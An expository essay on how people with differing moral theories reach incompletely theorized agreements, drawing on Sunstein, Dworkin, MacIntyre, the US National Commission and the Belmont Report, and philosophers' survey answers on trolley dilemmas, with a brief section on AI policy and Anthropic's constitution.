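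Mill's secondary ends are still fairly general. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) quotes Mill's remark and argues that people who disagree about general principles, as well as about theories, can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and that judges in a divided society should usually be content with that. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties leave some level of justification or detail unsettled.

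Judges often reach these agreements by comparing cases, which Sunstein describes as a form of casuistry. But while the casuists mainly wanted to explain how a person can know what is right in a case, Sunstein mainly wants to explain how people who have to decide together can agree on a decision that each would defend differently or could not defend in general terms.

### Three kinds of incomplete agreement

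People sometimes agree on an abstraction without agreeing on what follows from it. Almost everyone believes murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. The new constitutions of Eastern Europe contained many abstract provisions whose meaning people soon disputed. American legislators have set up regulatory agencies by agreeing only that safety rules must be "feasible" or must leave "a margin of safety". Officials who took no part in the agreement then have to decide, for example, how much of a chemical a factory may release.

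People may also agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about the theory behind it and the cases that fall under it. One of Sunstein's examples is the principle that governments may not discriminate by race. Its supporters share no common theory of equality, and they disagree about affirmative action and whether a prison may segregate inmates when racial tension is severe. Beauchamp and Childress's principles often work the same way. Two doctors can both respect autonomy, one for Mill's reasons and one for Kant's, and still disagree about whether to transfuse the unconscious man whose wallet holds an old card refusing blood.

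Sunstein is most interested in agreement on a particular outcome, together with a narrow reason for it. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, some because losing a species might upset an ecosystem, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can all vote to save a habitat on the ground that a rare species lives there. Similarly, judges might agree to uphold *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 decision that the constitution protected a right to abortion, although one wanted to respect precedent, another to protect women's equality and a third to protect privacy. (The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, after its membership had changed.)

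The US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, deliberately avoided choosing a theory. According to Stephen Breyer, one of its seven members and later a Supreme Court justice, some people urged the commission to give criminals what they deserved, which meant ranking crimes by seriousness. But the members ranked them differently, and sentences might have kept rising as one member or another insisted that the next crime was worse than the last. Others urged the commission to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission therefore started from the average sentences judges had given in the past and gave specific reasons where it departed from them. Breyer said it could not have done otherwise, because "there are such good arguments all over the place pointing in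 opposite directions".

This is good evidence that a group can write detailed rules without a shared theory, but it doesn't show that the rules were fair. Sunstein admits that the commission may have built ignorance, confusion or prejudice into its guidelines. For instance, if judges had been too lenient with fraudsters who seemed respectable to them, using the average would have preserved that leniency.

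### Rights without reasons

The best-known agreement of this sort is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain took part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights at the time. He reported that someone at one meeting was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed, but "on condition that no one asks us why".

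The delegates who settled the text avoided the question in much the same way. An early version of the first article said that nature had endowed human beings with reason and conscience. Brazil wanted to add that God had created them in his image. The delegates removed the mention of nature and left out God, so an atheist and a Catholic could both accept the article.

Maritain still thought the reasons mattered. He was sure that his own justification of human rights was correct, and he expected people with other philosophies to be sure of theirs. He thought only that they could share practical conclusions in the meantime, and he expected them to have much more trouble deciding how to rank the rights and how far one right should limit another.

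He was right to expect this, because the Declaration is mostly an agreement on abstractions. It includes a right to life but does not mention abortion or the death penalty. It includes medical care in the right to an adequate standard of living, but a health minister could not use it to choose between Daniels's programme for people with severe disabilities and his programme for people who are moderately ill. Even this agreement was incomplete, since forty-eight states voted for the Declaration and none against, but eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The episode supports Mill's remark about secondary ends better than it supports the claim that people can agree on hard cases.

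Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus also concerns agreement on general principles. He hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Christian might support freedom of religion because she thinks forced faith is worthless, a Kantian because he thinks people should govern their own lives, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, in which each side tolerates the other only because it is too weak to win.

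Sunstein accepts that both ideas are meant to explain how people with different outlooks can live together. But he says Rawls was more interested in people who agree on abstractions and disagree about particulars, while he is interested in people who do the reverse. He also doubts that citizens agree on abstractions as much as Rawls hoped, since they disagree about justice and about what makes a life good, and many distrust abstractions.

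A hospital ethics committee that wanted an overlapping consensus on what to tell dying patients would look for a principle of honesty that every member could endorse, and then apply it. If the committee followed Sunstein instead, it would decide only what to tell the woman with cancer, and give a reason no broader than necessary. That reason might be that she is lucid and needs to write her will, which even a member with no moral theory could accept.

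### Reasons for leaving theory out

Sunstein's simplest reason is that judges must decide many cases quickly and could not finish in time if they had to agree on first principles. Judges who can rely on precedents have more time for new questions.

Sunstein also thinks that narrow reasons help people respect one another. A judge can vote to uphold a right to abortion without denying that a fetus is a human being, or vote to strike down a death sentence without calling the penalty barbaric. Similarly, a chaplain and a nurse can agree to tell the dying woman the truth without arguing about whether she has a soul. Sunstein grants that people can also show respect by arguing. The woman's son may feel more respected by a nurse who tells him frankly what she believes than by a committee that gives him a carefully worded sentence about his mother's will.

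Narrow reasons are also supposed to make defeat easier to accept. When judges avoid large theories, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because the judges have not ruled out their deepest convictions, which may prevail in another case. This seems right for many disputes, such as those over contracts or sentencing. It is less convincing when the losers care mainly about the outcome. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child will get little comfort from a ruling that allows it on narrow grounds.

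He also argues that general theories are too crude. He thinks people value things in different ways that do not fit on a single scale, so a judge who bases all free speech law on democracy, or all property law on economic efficiency, will reach conclusions that conflict with firm judgments about particular cases. Many people find this plausible, but it is a claim about the nature of value that a utilitarian would reject, so someone who wants to leave theory aside for this reason has already taken a side in a theoretical dispute. The arguments from limited time and mutual respect avoid this problem because a utilitarian could accept both.

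Sunstein also argues that incomplete agreements leave room for moral views to change. If judges had adopted a complete theory of equality in the past, they might have frozen the law at that point. Instead, as each group brought its claims, they could ask whether discrimination based on sex, age or disability was like discrimination based on race. People once thought that homosexual relations were like incest, but many later came to find the comparison bizarre.

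But theory can also bring change sooner. Around 1785, Bentham used the principle of utility to argue that sex between men should not be a crime, though he did not publish the argument. Most of his contemporaries would have rejected it, and people who reasoned by comparison with the vices they already condemned had little reason to reconsider. As Sunstein acknowledges, whether comparing cases leads to reform depends on which cases people start from. American judges relied on the 1954 decision against segregated schools when they attacked segregation elsewhere, and they could not have made that comparison without it.

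A rule can be good even if it does not match the best theory. American police must warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. Under a careful philosophical account of voluntariness, some confessions made after the warning would be involuntary, and some made without it would be voluntary. Sunstein thinks courts should keep the rule anyway, because it is plausible and they can apply it reliably. Hospitals could defend a standard consent procedure in the same way. This is a good argument against expecting a theory to supply the wording of every rule, but people still need some idea of what makes consent voluntary to judge whether the procedure works tolerably well.

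### Where theory comes back in

Sunstein describes his position as a presumption against theory rather than a ban on it. He says agreement does not make an outcome good. Everyone might agree on the meaning of a rule that nobody under twenty may work, but the rule would still be unjust and inefficient. Some cases cannot be decided, or cannot be decided well, without a good deal of theory. If judges find a sound theory and can agree on it, they should use it. He thinks this may have happened in American competition law, which judges came to base largely on economic efficiency. But judges should adopt a fuller theory only when they are very sure it is correct.

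He also defends the presumption mainly for courts. He notes that the great arguments of principle in American history, including those made by Abraham Lincoln and Martin Luther King, took place mostly in politics. Judges can be modest partly because citizens and legislators are free to be more ambitious. Members of a public commission are somewhere between judges and legislators. Like judges, they disagree and have to produce a decision, but they may be recommending the first law on a subject.

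The difference matters because judges must usually follow precedent even when they think the earlier decision was wrong, so judges with opposed moral views still have common ground. Sunstein admits that comparing cases may be less useful in politics and morality, where people can reject the earlier verdict too. A nurse who thinks her hospital was wrong to deceive a patient last year has no duty to follow that decision with a patient this year. She and her colleagues may find other cases they agree on, but there is no guarantee that they will.

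### Asking who is affected

In a 1993 article on new reproductive technologies, such as in vitro fertilisation, Will Kymlicka proposed a way for public commissions to work without a shared moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him as holding that moral theory should have no place in making public policy on bioethical issues. He thought commissioners should instead identify everyone whose interests a policy would affect and ensure that it protects those interests. They could do this without agreeing on whether people's interests matter because of their rights, their happiness or a social contract.

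A commission on donor insemination might overlook the children conceived this way if it asked only whether adults should be free to use it. If it asked who is affected, it would include the children along with the woman, her partner, the donor and the donor's family, and would then want to know how such children fare. When a Canadian royal commission looked into this in the early 1990s, it found only one published follow-up study, carried out in Japan in 1968, so it had to rely on what people knew about adopted children, many of whom strongly want to learn about their biological parents. A utilitarian and a Kantian who read that evidence could easily agree that clinics should keep records of donors.

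The Canadian commission also decided against adopting a single theory, such as utilitarianism or natural law, partly because philosophers had not settled which theory was right. The commissioners also thought that people who shared a theory often disagreed about reproductive technology as much as people with different theories did. But they believed that all the main theories shared a moral point of view, from which every person matters and we must take account of how our decisions affect people's lives. This is close to Kymlicka's idea, but the commissioners added an "ethic of care", which puts preventing conflict and sustaining relationships before ruling on rival claims. They also added eight unranked principles, including individual autonomy, equality, protection of the vulnerable and the non-commercialization of reproduction.

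It is debatable whether the commissioners left theory aside. One of their objections to the traditional theories was that these treat people mainly as individuals defending their own interests, when human beings are connected to one another in families and communities. That is a view about human nature that a liberal philosopher could dispute. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) objected in *On reproductive technologies* that the commission's principles were bound to be controversial, even where people might agree with a recommendation on other grounds. It complained that the commissioners appealed to human dignity and harm to society without always weighing these against the costs of restricting people's choices. Sunstein could cite this as a reason to say less, since a critic may accept a recommendation but object to the principle behind it. But a commission that gave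 no principles would have left Canadians wondering why they should accept its advice.

Kymlicka's simpler approach is also difficult to apply, because a commission must decide who counts as affected. Nobody disputes that a child born through donor insemination has interests. But if a commission is considering research that destroys embryos, some members will put the embryo at the top of the list of affected parties and others will leave it off. They cannot resolve this disagreement by looking harder for affected parties. The Canadian commissioners took the middle position that embryos are not legal persons but deserve respect because of their origins and potential. A Catholic member could reasonably have regarded that as a rejection of her view.

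A list of affected people also doesn't settle what a commission should do when their interests conflict. Infertile women told the Canadian commissioners that they could decide for themselves if they had full information. Others argued that the interests of women as a group should take precedence over those of individual women. The commissioners replied that a caring society must take both seriously, which is true but leaves open what to do when one side must lose. Kymlicka's approach is probably most useful for keeping a commission from overlooking people, and less useful for settling conflicts between them.

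### Dworkin's reply

Ronald Dworkin replied to Sunstein in a 1997 article, *In Praise of Theory*. He agreed that judges do not usually begin with a moral theory. But somebody may object that any reason a judge gives conflicts with other decisions or is not a good reason at all. The judge then has to defend it with a more general reason, which may also face an objection. Dworkin called this justificatory ascent. Nobody can know in advance how general a judge's reasons will have to become, so he thought that judges could not adopt a policy of relying only on specific ones.

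Sunstein discusses an American case that is a good test of this view. A law banned the sale of babies, and a couple paid a woman to carry a child for them. The majority of the court held that this was not a baby sale, because the child would not have existed without the arrangement and the woman was not a poor mother under pressure to give up a child she already had. The dissenting judges thought surrogacy carried all the dangers of selling babies. Neither side offered a theory of parenthood or markets.

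Dworkin would ask why selling babies is wrong. If it is wrong because it tempts desperate parents to part with their children, the majority's distinction makes sense. But if it is wrong because nobody should treat a human being as property, it hardly matters that the child did not exist when the couple signed the contract. The judges need some answer to this question before they can tell whether the two cases are relevantly alike.

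Sunstein thinks a court can avoid the moral question. The legislature had not considered surrogacy when it banned the sale of babies, and surrogacy is at least plausibly different, so the court should leave the matter to elected politicians. This is a sensible answer for a court. It rests on a general principle about the proper role of judges, which people can accept whatever they think of surrogacy. However, it works only because somebody else can take up the moral question. The Canadian commission could not leave the question to others, because advising the government on surrogacy was part of its job. It justified its view with the principle that reproduction should not be commercial, which it said largely followed from other principles, such as equality and respect for human dignity. Dworkin would expect this move to more general reasons.

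Sunstein also overstates how much agreement narrow reasoning produces. He discusses the surrogacy case alongside one about affirmative action and one about a man who traded a gun for cocaine. In the cocaine case, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the man had "used" a firearm in a drug crime, which carried a minimum sentence of thirty years. The majority said he had, because putting a gun into the hands of drug dealers is dangerous. Justice Antonin Scalia said he had not, because he never threatened to shoot anyone. In all three cases, the judges compared the new facts with clear examples and disagreed. The courts could still act because they decide by majority vote.

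Dworkin's argument does not show that practitioners need a complete moral theory. When the dying woman's son asks for a justification, the doctor might say that lucid adults are entitled to make their own plans for the end of their lives. If the son accepts this, the doctor can stop there, without appealing to a theory such as Kant's. But a doctor who refuses in principle to go further could not answer a son who was not satisfied, and Dworkin is right that she cannot know beforehand whether he will be.

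The nurse could also answer the son by appealing to his mother's rights, and the chaplain by appealing to her soul. Each has a justification, but the committee as a whole has only the narrow reason its members agreed on. Dworkin wanted courts to decide cases by a single coherent set of principles, so he would regard this as a defect. Sunstein regards it as normal, and thinks a court's authority depends more on its place among democratic institutions than on how well its principles fit together. A hospital ethics committee may find it harder to claim authority on that basis, since nobody elected it.

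### Agreements about artificial intelligence

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to people working on artificial intelligence policy. Some were mainly worried about existing problems, such as biased algorithms, and others about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on particular policies where their disagreement was hard to resolve and action was urgent. For example, both might want researchers to be more careful about publishing work that others could misuse, one group because it fears fraud and disinformation, and the other because it fears the open development of dangerous systems. Much of the groups' disagreement is about evidence and timing rather than moral theory, so the proposal extends Sunstein's argument as well as applying it. Stix and Maas also warned that such an agreement can cut short a discussion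 that might have led to a better policy. They thought the worst result would be agreement on a vague principle, such as that developers should ensure responsible development, which would hide the disagreement without producing a policy.

Anthropic applied a related idea to a single agent in the constitution it published in 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. The company emphasizes ethical practice more than theory, and wants the models to handle real situations well without first settling the foundations of ethics. It also wants them to remain uncertain between moral views rather than adopt one fixed framework. Sunstein had noted that individuals, too, can avoid choosing between theories when they can act without choosing. But a person can't settle a conflict between theories by majority vote, so if two she takes seriously recommend different things,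 she has to find some other way to decide.

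## What happened on the US National Commission, 1974 to 1978

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects is the example philosophers most often cite of a group that agreed without sharing a moral theory. The US Congress created it in July 1974 to recommend rules for experiments on people, especially fetuses, children, prisoners and patients in mental institutions. Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff, and the experience led him to doubt that principles make moral verdicts any more certain.

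Five of the eleven commissioners were doctors or scientists. The others were three lawyers, two specialists in religious ethics, and Dorothy Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women. Toulmin says the scientists never sided together against the rest, although many onlookers had expected endless quarrels and a joke of the time held that "matters of eternal principle" would now be "decided by a six to five vote". The members nearly always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They diverged only afterwards, when they explained which principles justified what they had agreed, with Catholics citing Catholic principles and humanists citing humanist ones.

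In a 2004 interview for the US Department of Health and Human Services, Toulmin estimated that perhaps two of the eleven members disagreed with the others on each topic. The commission's reports largely support that estimate, but they give less support to his claim that the members disagreed about principles only after they had agreed about cases.

### The votes on fetal research

Congress wanted the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to report on fetal research first, and gave it four months. Until the commission made its recommendations, Congress had suspended government-funded research on living fetuses before or after an induced abortion, except to save the fetus. The commission's *Research on the Fetus* (1975) describes seven meetings on the subject, a public hearing with 23 witnesses, and papers from ethicists with views as far apart as Joseph Fletcher's and Paul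 Ramsey's. Toulmin wrote an analysis of where the ethicists agreed.

Ten of the sixteen recommendations passed with no votes against. For example, everyone supported research meant to treat a sick fetus, and everyone opposed paying women to have abortions for the sake of research. The members disagreed on all or part of the other six.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A father may veto research on a pregnant woman that is not meant to treat her, where abortion is not at issue | 8 | 1 |
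| He may also do so where she expects to have an abortion | 5 | 4 |
| Researchers may study a fetus before a planned abortion, within limits | 8 | 1 |
| They may study a fetus during an abortion, or one outside the womb that cannot survive, within limits | 8 | 1 |
| Research plans should not determine a doctor's advice about abortion | 6 | 2 |
| Research on abortion techniques should continue | 6 | 2 |
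| The government should end the suspension of fetal research at once | 9 | 1 |

All but one of these votes concerned abortion. The commissioners had chosen not to address directly whether a fetus is a person. They could agree without settling that question when the research might help the fetus, but agreement was harder when the fetus was going to die anyway.

On this point, the report describes the reverse of what Toulmin remembered. The members basically agreed on a principle of equality, which gives a fetus the same protection whether or not the woman plans an abortion. They disagreed about how to apply it. Suppose researchers want to give pregnant women a drug that could injure a fetus two months later. Some members held that researchers should not give it to a woman planning an abortion if they would not give it to a woman continuing her pregnancy. Others replied that the drug posed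 little risk to a fetus that would be aborted within two weeks, even allowing for the chance that the woman would change her mind. The commission recommended that a national review body decide such cases.

David Louisell, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the majority had abandoned equality. In his dissent, reprinted in *National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1976), he answered the argument that these fetuses would die anyway by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He thought no principle could justify the exception. He also wrote that members had stated the stricter reading of equality during their deliberations, so at least some of them were arguing about principles before they voted.

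Karen Lebacqz, a professor of Christian ethics, supported most of the report but added her own statement. The recommendation on dying fetuses set no limit on risk, and she accepted this only on the assumption that a fetus of less than twenty weeks feels no pain, which experts disputed. She also thought its ban on "significant procedural changes" to an abortion solely for research was ambiguous. In her view, a fully informed woman could choose to delay her abortion for research, though not beyond the twentieth week. Other members wanted research to have no influence on the abortion at all. The recommendation passed by eight votes to one, so the members who supported it probably did not all interpret it the same way.

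### A year of deadlock over children

The commissioners had more time to consider research on children, but they found it no easier. Beauchamp (2006) recalls in *Children and Clinical Research* that for about a year their discussions kept "grinding to a halt" over how much risk researchers could impose on a child who would not benefit. Some members feared that strict limits would stop pediatric research and so harm children who fell ill in the future. Others objected to using children for science without their consent. Most members were between these positions and reluctant to choose.

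In *Research Involving Children* (1977), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects defined minimal risk as the risk that healthy children normally meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Taking a blood sample would count as minimal risk. The majority of the commissioners decided that researchers could slightly exceed minimal risk if the procedures resembled ones the children had already experienced and the study was likely to yield important knowledge about their disorder. Under this rule, a researcher might be able to perform an extra spinal tap on a child with leukaemia who had already had several, but not on a healthy child.

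The majority reached this compromise partly by comparing cases, much as Toulmin describes. But two members dissented, and both attacked the reasoning behind it. Robert Cooke, a doctor, wrote that the commission could appeal only to utility. Robert Turtle, a lawyer, called the rationale "strictly utilitarian" and said it created a "doubly disadvantaged class of children", who were already sick and would now bear an extra risk. Beauchamp agrees that the majority relied heavily on the benefit to the public, but he denies that this was their only moral commitment.

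Toulmin could point out that only two people dissented, and that a doctor and a lawyer were on the same side. But in disagreeing about the verdict, the members also disagreed about how far benefits to some people can justify risks to others, one of the main questions dividing utilitarians from their critics. The year of deadlock also suggests that comparing cases did not help the members agree as easily as he remembered.

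Albert Jonsen, who later wrote *The Abuse of Casuistry* with Toulmin, was one of the commissioners. In his 2004 interview, HHS's *Albert Jonsen*, he recalls that they almost reached a "dead-end" over urgent research, such as work on preventing polio, that might expose children to more than minimal risk without benefiting them. Such research seemed to go against all their principles, but they could imagine an emergency that would justify it. They decided that someone would have to judge the actual emergency when it came. A casuist would approve, since nobody could know the details in advance. However, the difficulty arose only because the principles mattered to the members' reasoning.

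### Prisoners

Commissioners and staff visited four prisons and interviewed inmates for *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Jonsen told HHS that the coercion they found was very different from what they had imagined. Much of it came from other prisoners, who used research to do favours for friends and punish enemies.

The title of Branson's (1977) article *Prison Research* sums up the commission's answer on research with prisoners as "No, unless ...". The commission doubted that prisoners could freely consent. Its conclusion was less daunting than it would have been a few years earlier, because eight states and the Federal Bureau of Prisons had already moved to abandon prison research. Beauchamp, who joined the staff that year, said in 2004 that he had never liked the commission's report.

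### Agreement on three words

Congress had also told the commission to identify the basic ethical principles of research on human beings. The members held a four-day retreat in February 1976 at the Belmont Conference Center in Maryland, which gave its name to *The Belmont Report* (1978). They chose three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. These principles mainly require informed consent, a careful comparison of risks and benefits, and a fair choice of subjects.

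Beauchamp joined after the retreat to write the report. In a 2004 HHS interview, *Tom Beauchamp*, he says he asked the staff director, Michael Yesley, what the three principles meant. Yesley was not sure and doubted that the commissioners were, but told Beauchamp it was his job to find out. Beauchamp found "complete agreement on these three words", but the meaning of the words and the relationship between the principles remained open.

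The commissioners thought his first draft was too philosophical and had him remove references to philosophers such as Kant and Mill. He estimates that their formal discussions of the report, over almost two years, would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript. That is very little for a statement of the principles behind all their work, though they also discussed it by telephone and sent comments to the staff.

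Beauchamp had a serious objection to the principle of respect for persons, which covered both people who could make their own decisions and people who could not. As a result, the commissioners sometimes protected a young child in the name of respect and sometimes in the name of beneficence, for basically the same reason. He wanted to separate the two ideas, but Kenneth Ryan, the chairman, refused to reopen the discussion.

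This complicates Toulmin's account, because the commissioners did agree on principles as long as nobody spelled them out. Sunstein would call this agreement on an abstraction, and it committed them to little. Unlike most of the commission's earlier reports, *The Belmont Report* made no specific recommendations for the government. At the time, Jonsen considered it secondary to the proposed regulations, and Beauchamp thought he had been given the job of drafting it because nobody else wanted it.

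The Belmont Report also does not explain what to do when its principles conflict. Toulmin told HHS that the commissioners had been "too easily satisfied" with stating the principles and had not thought enough about how to balance them. Jonsen, in *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, agrees that they gave no method for balancing them, but thinks a careful reader will see that consent has priority. Beauchamp says he wrote the report to give the principles equal weight, though in practice respect for persons came first and justice a distant third. Conflict between the principles had already divided the commissioners over children, who cannot give consent themselves.

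### Did the verdicts come before the principles?

Jonsen says the commissioners believed in principles but "worked as casuists". On his account, they took the principles seriously as general rules, then looked at the circumstances to decide whether an exception was justified. He compares this to how the US Supreme Court handles conflicts between constitutional rights. The Bill of Rights does not rank these rights, so the judges have to resolve each conflict in the case before them.

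Some of the verdicts came before the principles. The commissioners finished the report on fetuses before the retreat, and they had begun their long argument about children by the time Beauchamp started writing. He says this argument gave him his framework. He also kept checking his drafts against the earlier reports for consistency. To that extent, the principles summarized what the commissioners had already decided.

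But the fetus report had already named avoiding harm, treating people fairly and obtaining informed consent among its "valid and binding" principles. These are close to the three principles in *The Belmont Report*. According to the commission's transcript, formal deliberation on prisoners began only in March 1976, a month after the retreat. It seems most likely that the members started with rough principles, used them to discuss cases, and refined them afterwards. That process is closer to reflective equilibrium than to Toulmin's account.

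The commissioners also agreed that utilitarianism was dangerous. Jonsen says that the scholars who informed their study of principles unanimously rejected a utilitarian approach. (Fletcher, a utilitarian, had contributed to the fetus report, so this cannot be true of everyone they consulted.) Jonsen regards the rejection of "crass social utilitarianism" as the report's most fundamental reform. The commissioners did not need a complete theory to agree on this, but it was still a theoretical commitment, and Cooke and Turtle used it against the majority.

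### How much one commission can show

The main witnesses each had a stake in the story. Working together on the commission led Toulmin and Jonsen to write their defence of casuistry. Beauchamp was writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress while he drafted *The Belmont Report*, and he says that ideas passed between the two texts. Unsurprisingly, Toulmin and Jonsen remember comparing cases, while Beauchamp remembers balancing principles.

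Their memories are also imperfect. Beauchamp recalls that he, Toulmin and Jonsen finished the report at the National Institutes of Health, while Jonsen remembers the last round of cutting at his home in San Francisco, with a different group. These may have been separate meetings. In 2004, Toulmin wrongly described the Tuskegee study as a series of cancer injections. In that study, US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The patients injected with cancer cells were at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, as Katz, Brown and colleagues record.

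Everyone on the commission condemned the Tuskegee study, which makes it a good candidate for a paradigm case. Toulmin called it a "backstop" against which the members could compare harder cases, and Jonsen called it "a constant echo". Beauchamp, however, thought it was a "big red flag" that did little to help them decide what to do about fetuses, children or prisoners. He has a point about the hardest questions. The men at Tuskegee had not consented and got no benefit from a study that let them sicken and die, so their case is a poor guide to whether a sick child may have one more spinal tap with a parent's permission. But the shared horror probably made it easier for the members to agree that consent mattered and that researchers should stop relying on poor and powerless subjects.

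The members were also a fairly select group, since eight of the eleven worked at universities or seminaries when they were appointed. None was a professor of philosophy, and the different principles Toulmin describes were mostly religious or humanist. His account is therefore better evidence that people of different faiths can agree on rules for research than that committed utilitarians and Kantians can.

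Congress had made the commissioners' task easier in some ways. It told them which groups to study and asked for recommendations to a government department, so they had to produce rules that officials could use. They did not have to decide whether abortion should be legal, because the Supreme Court had done so in *Roe v. Wade* the year before Congress created the commission. But the deadline for the fetus report left them little time to reconsider. Louisell complained that the members adopted the recommendation on abortion techniques at their last meeting, without any preparation. Some bioethicists suspect that political appointments largely determine what such bodies decide. Beauchamp strongly denies that this was true of the commission. The long struggle over research on children supports him, since a group with a predetermined answer would probably not have needed a year to reach it.

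The members sometimes agreed only on who should decide. They wanted a national ethics board to handle questions on which views seemed impossible to reconcile, including disputed experiments on fetuses. About twenty years after *The Belmont Report*, Jonsen told another federal commission that the board existed only as "an ignored imperative" in the regulations.

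## Whether disagreement about theory carries over to cases

Members of the National Commission often agreed on rules for research while citing different principles. In *Does Applied Ethics Rest on a Mistake?* (1984), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that this kind of agreement is common and that applied ethics therefore cannot be the application of ethical theory to cases. The paper appeared in The Monist's *Ethics and the Modern World*, alongside the one in which Beauchamp proposed dropping the distinction between applied ethics and theory.

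### MacIntyre's argument

MacIntyre argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes him, that people who disagree widely about the rules of morality agree fairly easily about what to do in a high proportion of cases. If applied ethics consisted of applying moral rules to cases, people would have to be able to know the rules before they considered any case, and those who disagreed about the rules should also disagree about the cases. Because they so often agree, MacIntyre concluded that nobody first grasps the rules independently and then asks how they apply.

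He also claimed that no rule exists apart from its application. On her first day, a student nurse may be able to recite the rule that nurses must keep patients' confidences, but not know that she is allowed to tell the night shift about a patient's HIV and must not tell his employer. On MacIntyre's view, learning this is part of learning what the rule is. He admitted that this leaves no room for timeless moral principles. When hospitals put their records on computers and had to work out who could look at them, they were changing the rule as well as applying it.

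MacIntyre suggested that when a group seems to be reaching agreement by rational argument, its members are often reopening very old philosophical questions, particularly in medical ethics. For example, a committee discussing the use of a ventilator may be arguing, without realizing it, about what makes someone a person. He did not infer that people who agree about cases can do without philosophy.

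### Different rules, same answer

The argument assumes that people who start from different rules will reach different verdicts, but they often reach the same one. Suppose one doctor calculates a child's dose of a painkiller from her weight and another from her age. For a child of average size, both give the same dose. Someone who watched them treat only children of average size would see no disagreement, but would be wrong to infer that neither doctor was applying a rule. Their doses would differ for a very small ten-year-old.

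Moral theories can overlap in the same way. A utilitarian surgeon and a Kantian one will both refuse to operate drunk, and each may have applied her theory correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing Toulmin's account of the commission, similarly questions whether agreement about cases among people who disagree about theory is a good enough reason to abandon the applied model.

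So the drunk surgeon case doesn't help test MacIntyre's conclusion. Testing it requires cases in which people's theories imply different verdicts. If people agree about those cases too, at least some of them are not getting their verdicts from their theories.

A defender of MacIntyre could still ask why the theories overlap so much. The two dosing rules overlap because older children are usually heavier, but it is less obvious why maximizing happiness and respecting persons should so often require the same action. The main reason is probably that philosophers revise or drop theories that conflict with firm verdicts, as they would a theory that allowed slavery. This would support the claim that people had reached many verdicts before anyone produced the theories that now imply them, but not the stronger claim that rules exist only in their application.

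### Philosophers on the footbridge

How often people who disagree about moral theory also disagree about cases is an empirical question. The best evidence about philosophers comes from surveys conducted in 2009 and 2020 by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. The 2020 survey had 1,785 respondents, 23 per cent of those invited. They divided almost evenly on moral theory: 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism, with some choosing more than one.

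They also answered two questions about a runaway tram that will kill five people. In the first version, a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Here 63 per cent said one ought to switch and 13 per cent said one ought not to. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the tram's path. Here 22 per cent said one ought to push and 56 per cent said one ought not to. Most of the others were undecided, found the question unclear or thought it had no correct answer.

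Moral theories should give different answers in the footbridge case. The simplest form of consequentialism recommends pushing, because one death is better than five, while most deontologists think pushing wrongs the man. Of the 482 consequentialists who gave a clear answer, 230 (48 per cent) would push. Of the 845 philosophers who rejected consequentialism, 115 (14 per cent) would. The correlation between consequentialism and pushing is 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Disagreement about theory does carry over to this case, but slightly more than half of the consequentialists would not push, which is the answer one would expect from their opponents.

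These figures also tell us how likely two philosophers are to disagree. If we pick a consequentialist and a non-consequentialist at random, they disagree when one would push and the other would not:

(0.48 × 0.86) + (0.52 × 0.14) ≈ 0.48

If we pick two consequentialists instead, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.48 × 0.52, or about 50 per cent. So two people who share this theory are no more likely to agree about the footbridge than two people who don't. Two non-consequentialists disagree only about 24 per cent of the time, even though non-consequentialists include both deontologists and virtue ethicists.

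It is not clear why so many consequentialists would refuse to push. Some may be rule utilitarians, and a rule against pushing people off bridges probably does more good than harm. They would then be applying their theory, so the applied model could explain their refusal. Others may be more confident that pushing is wrong than that consequentialism is true, which is closer to what MacIntyre and the casuists would expect.

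Other studies have found the same general pattern. The *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online discussion of moral dilemmas, describes data that Fiery Cushman and Eric Schwitzgebel collected from 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. The consequentialists among them were more willing to endorse harming one person to save others. In two other studies, Nick Byrd found that people who preferred consequentialism to deontology were more likely to divert the tram.

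However, none of this shows that the theory came first. A student who thinks it obvious that one should save the five may become a consequentialist for that reason, and one who is horrified by the push may become a Kantian. A survey would find the same correlation whether the theory or the judgment came first.

There is also evidence that philosophers' verdicts depend on things no theory mentions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* that the way a moral puzzle was presented had a large effect on philosophers' answers. The order of the two tram questions also mattered in the 2020 survey. Among philosophers who would not push the man and who took a side on the other question, 84 per cent would switch the tram if they answered that question first, but only 67 per cent would if they had already considered the footbridge.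 Presumably, thinking about the push made them notice that switching also kills someone. That is reasonable, but the order of the questions should not affect someone who deduces both answers from a settled theory.

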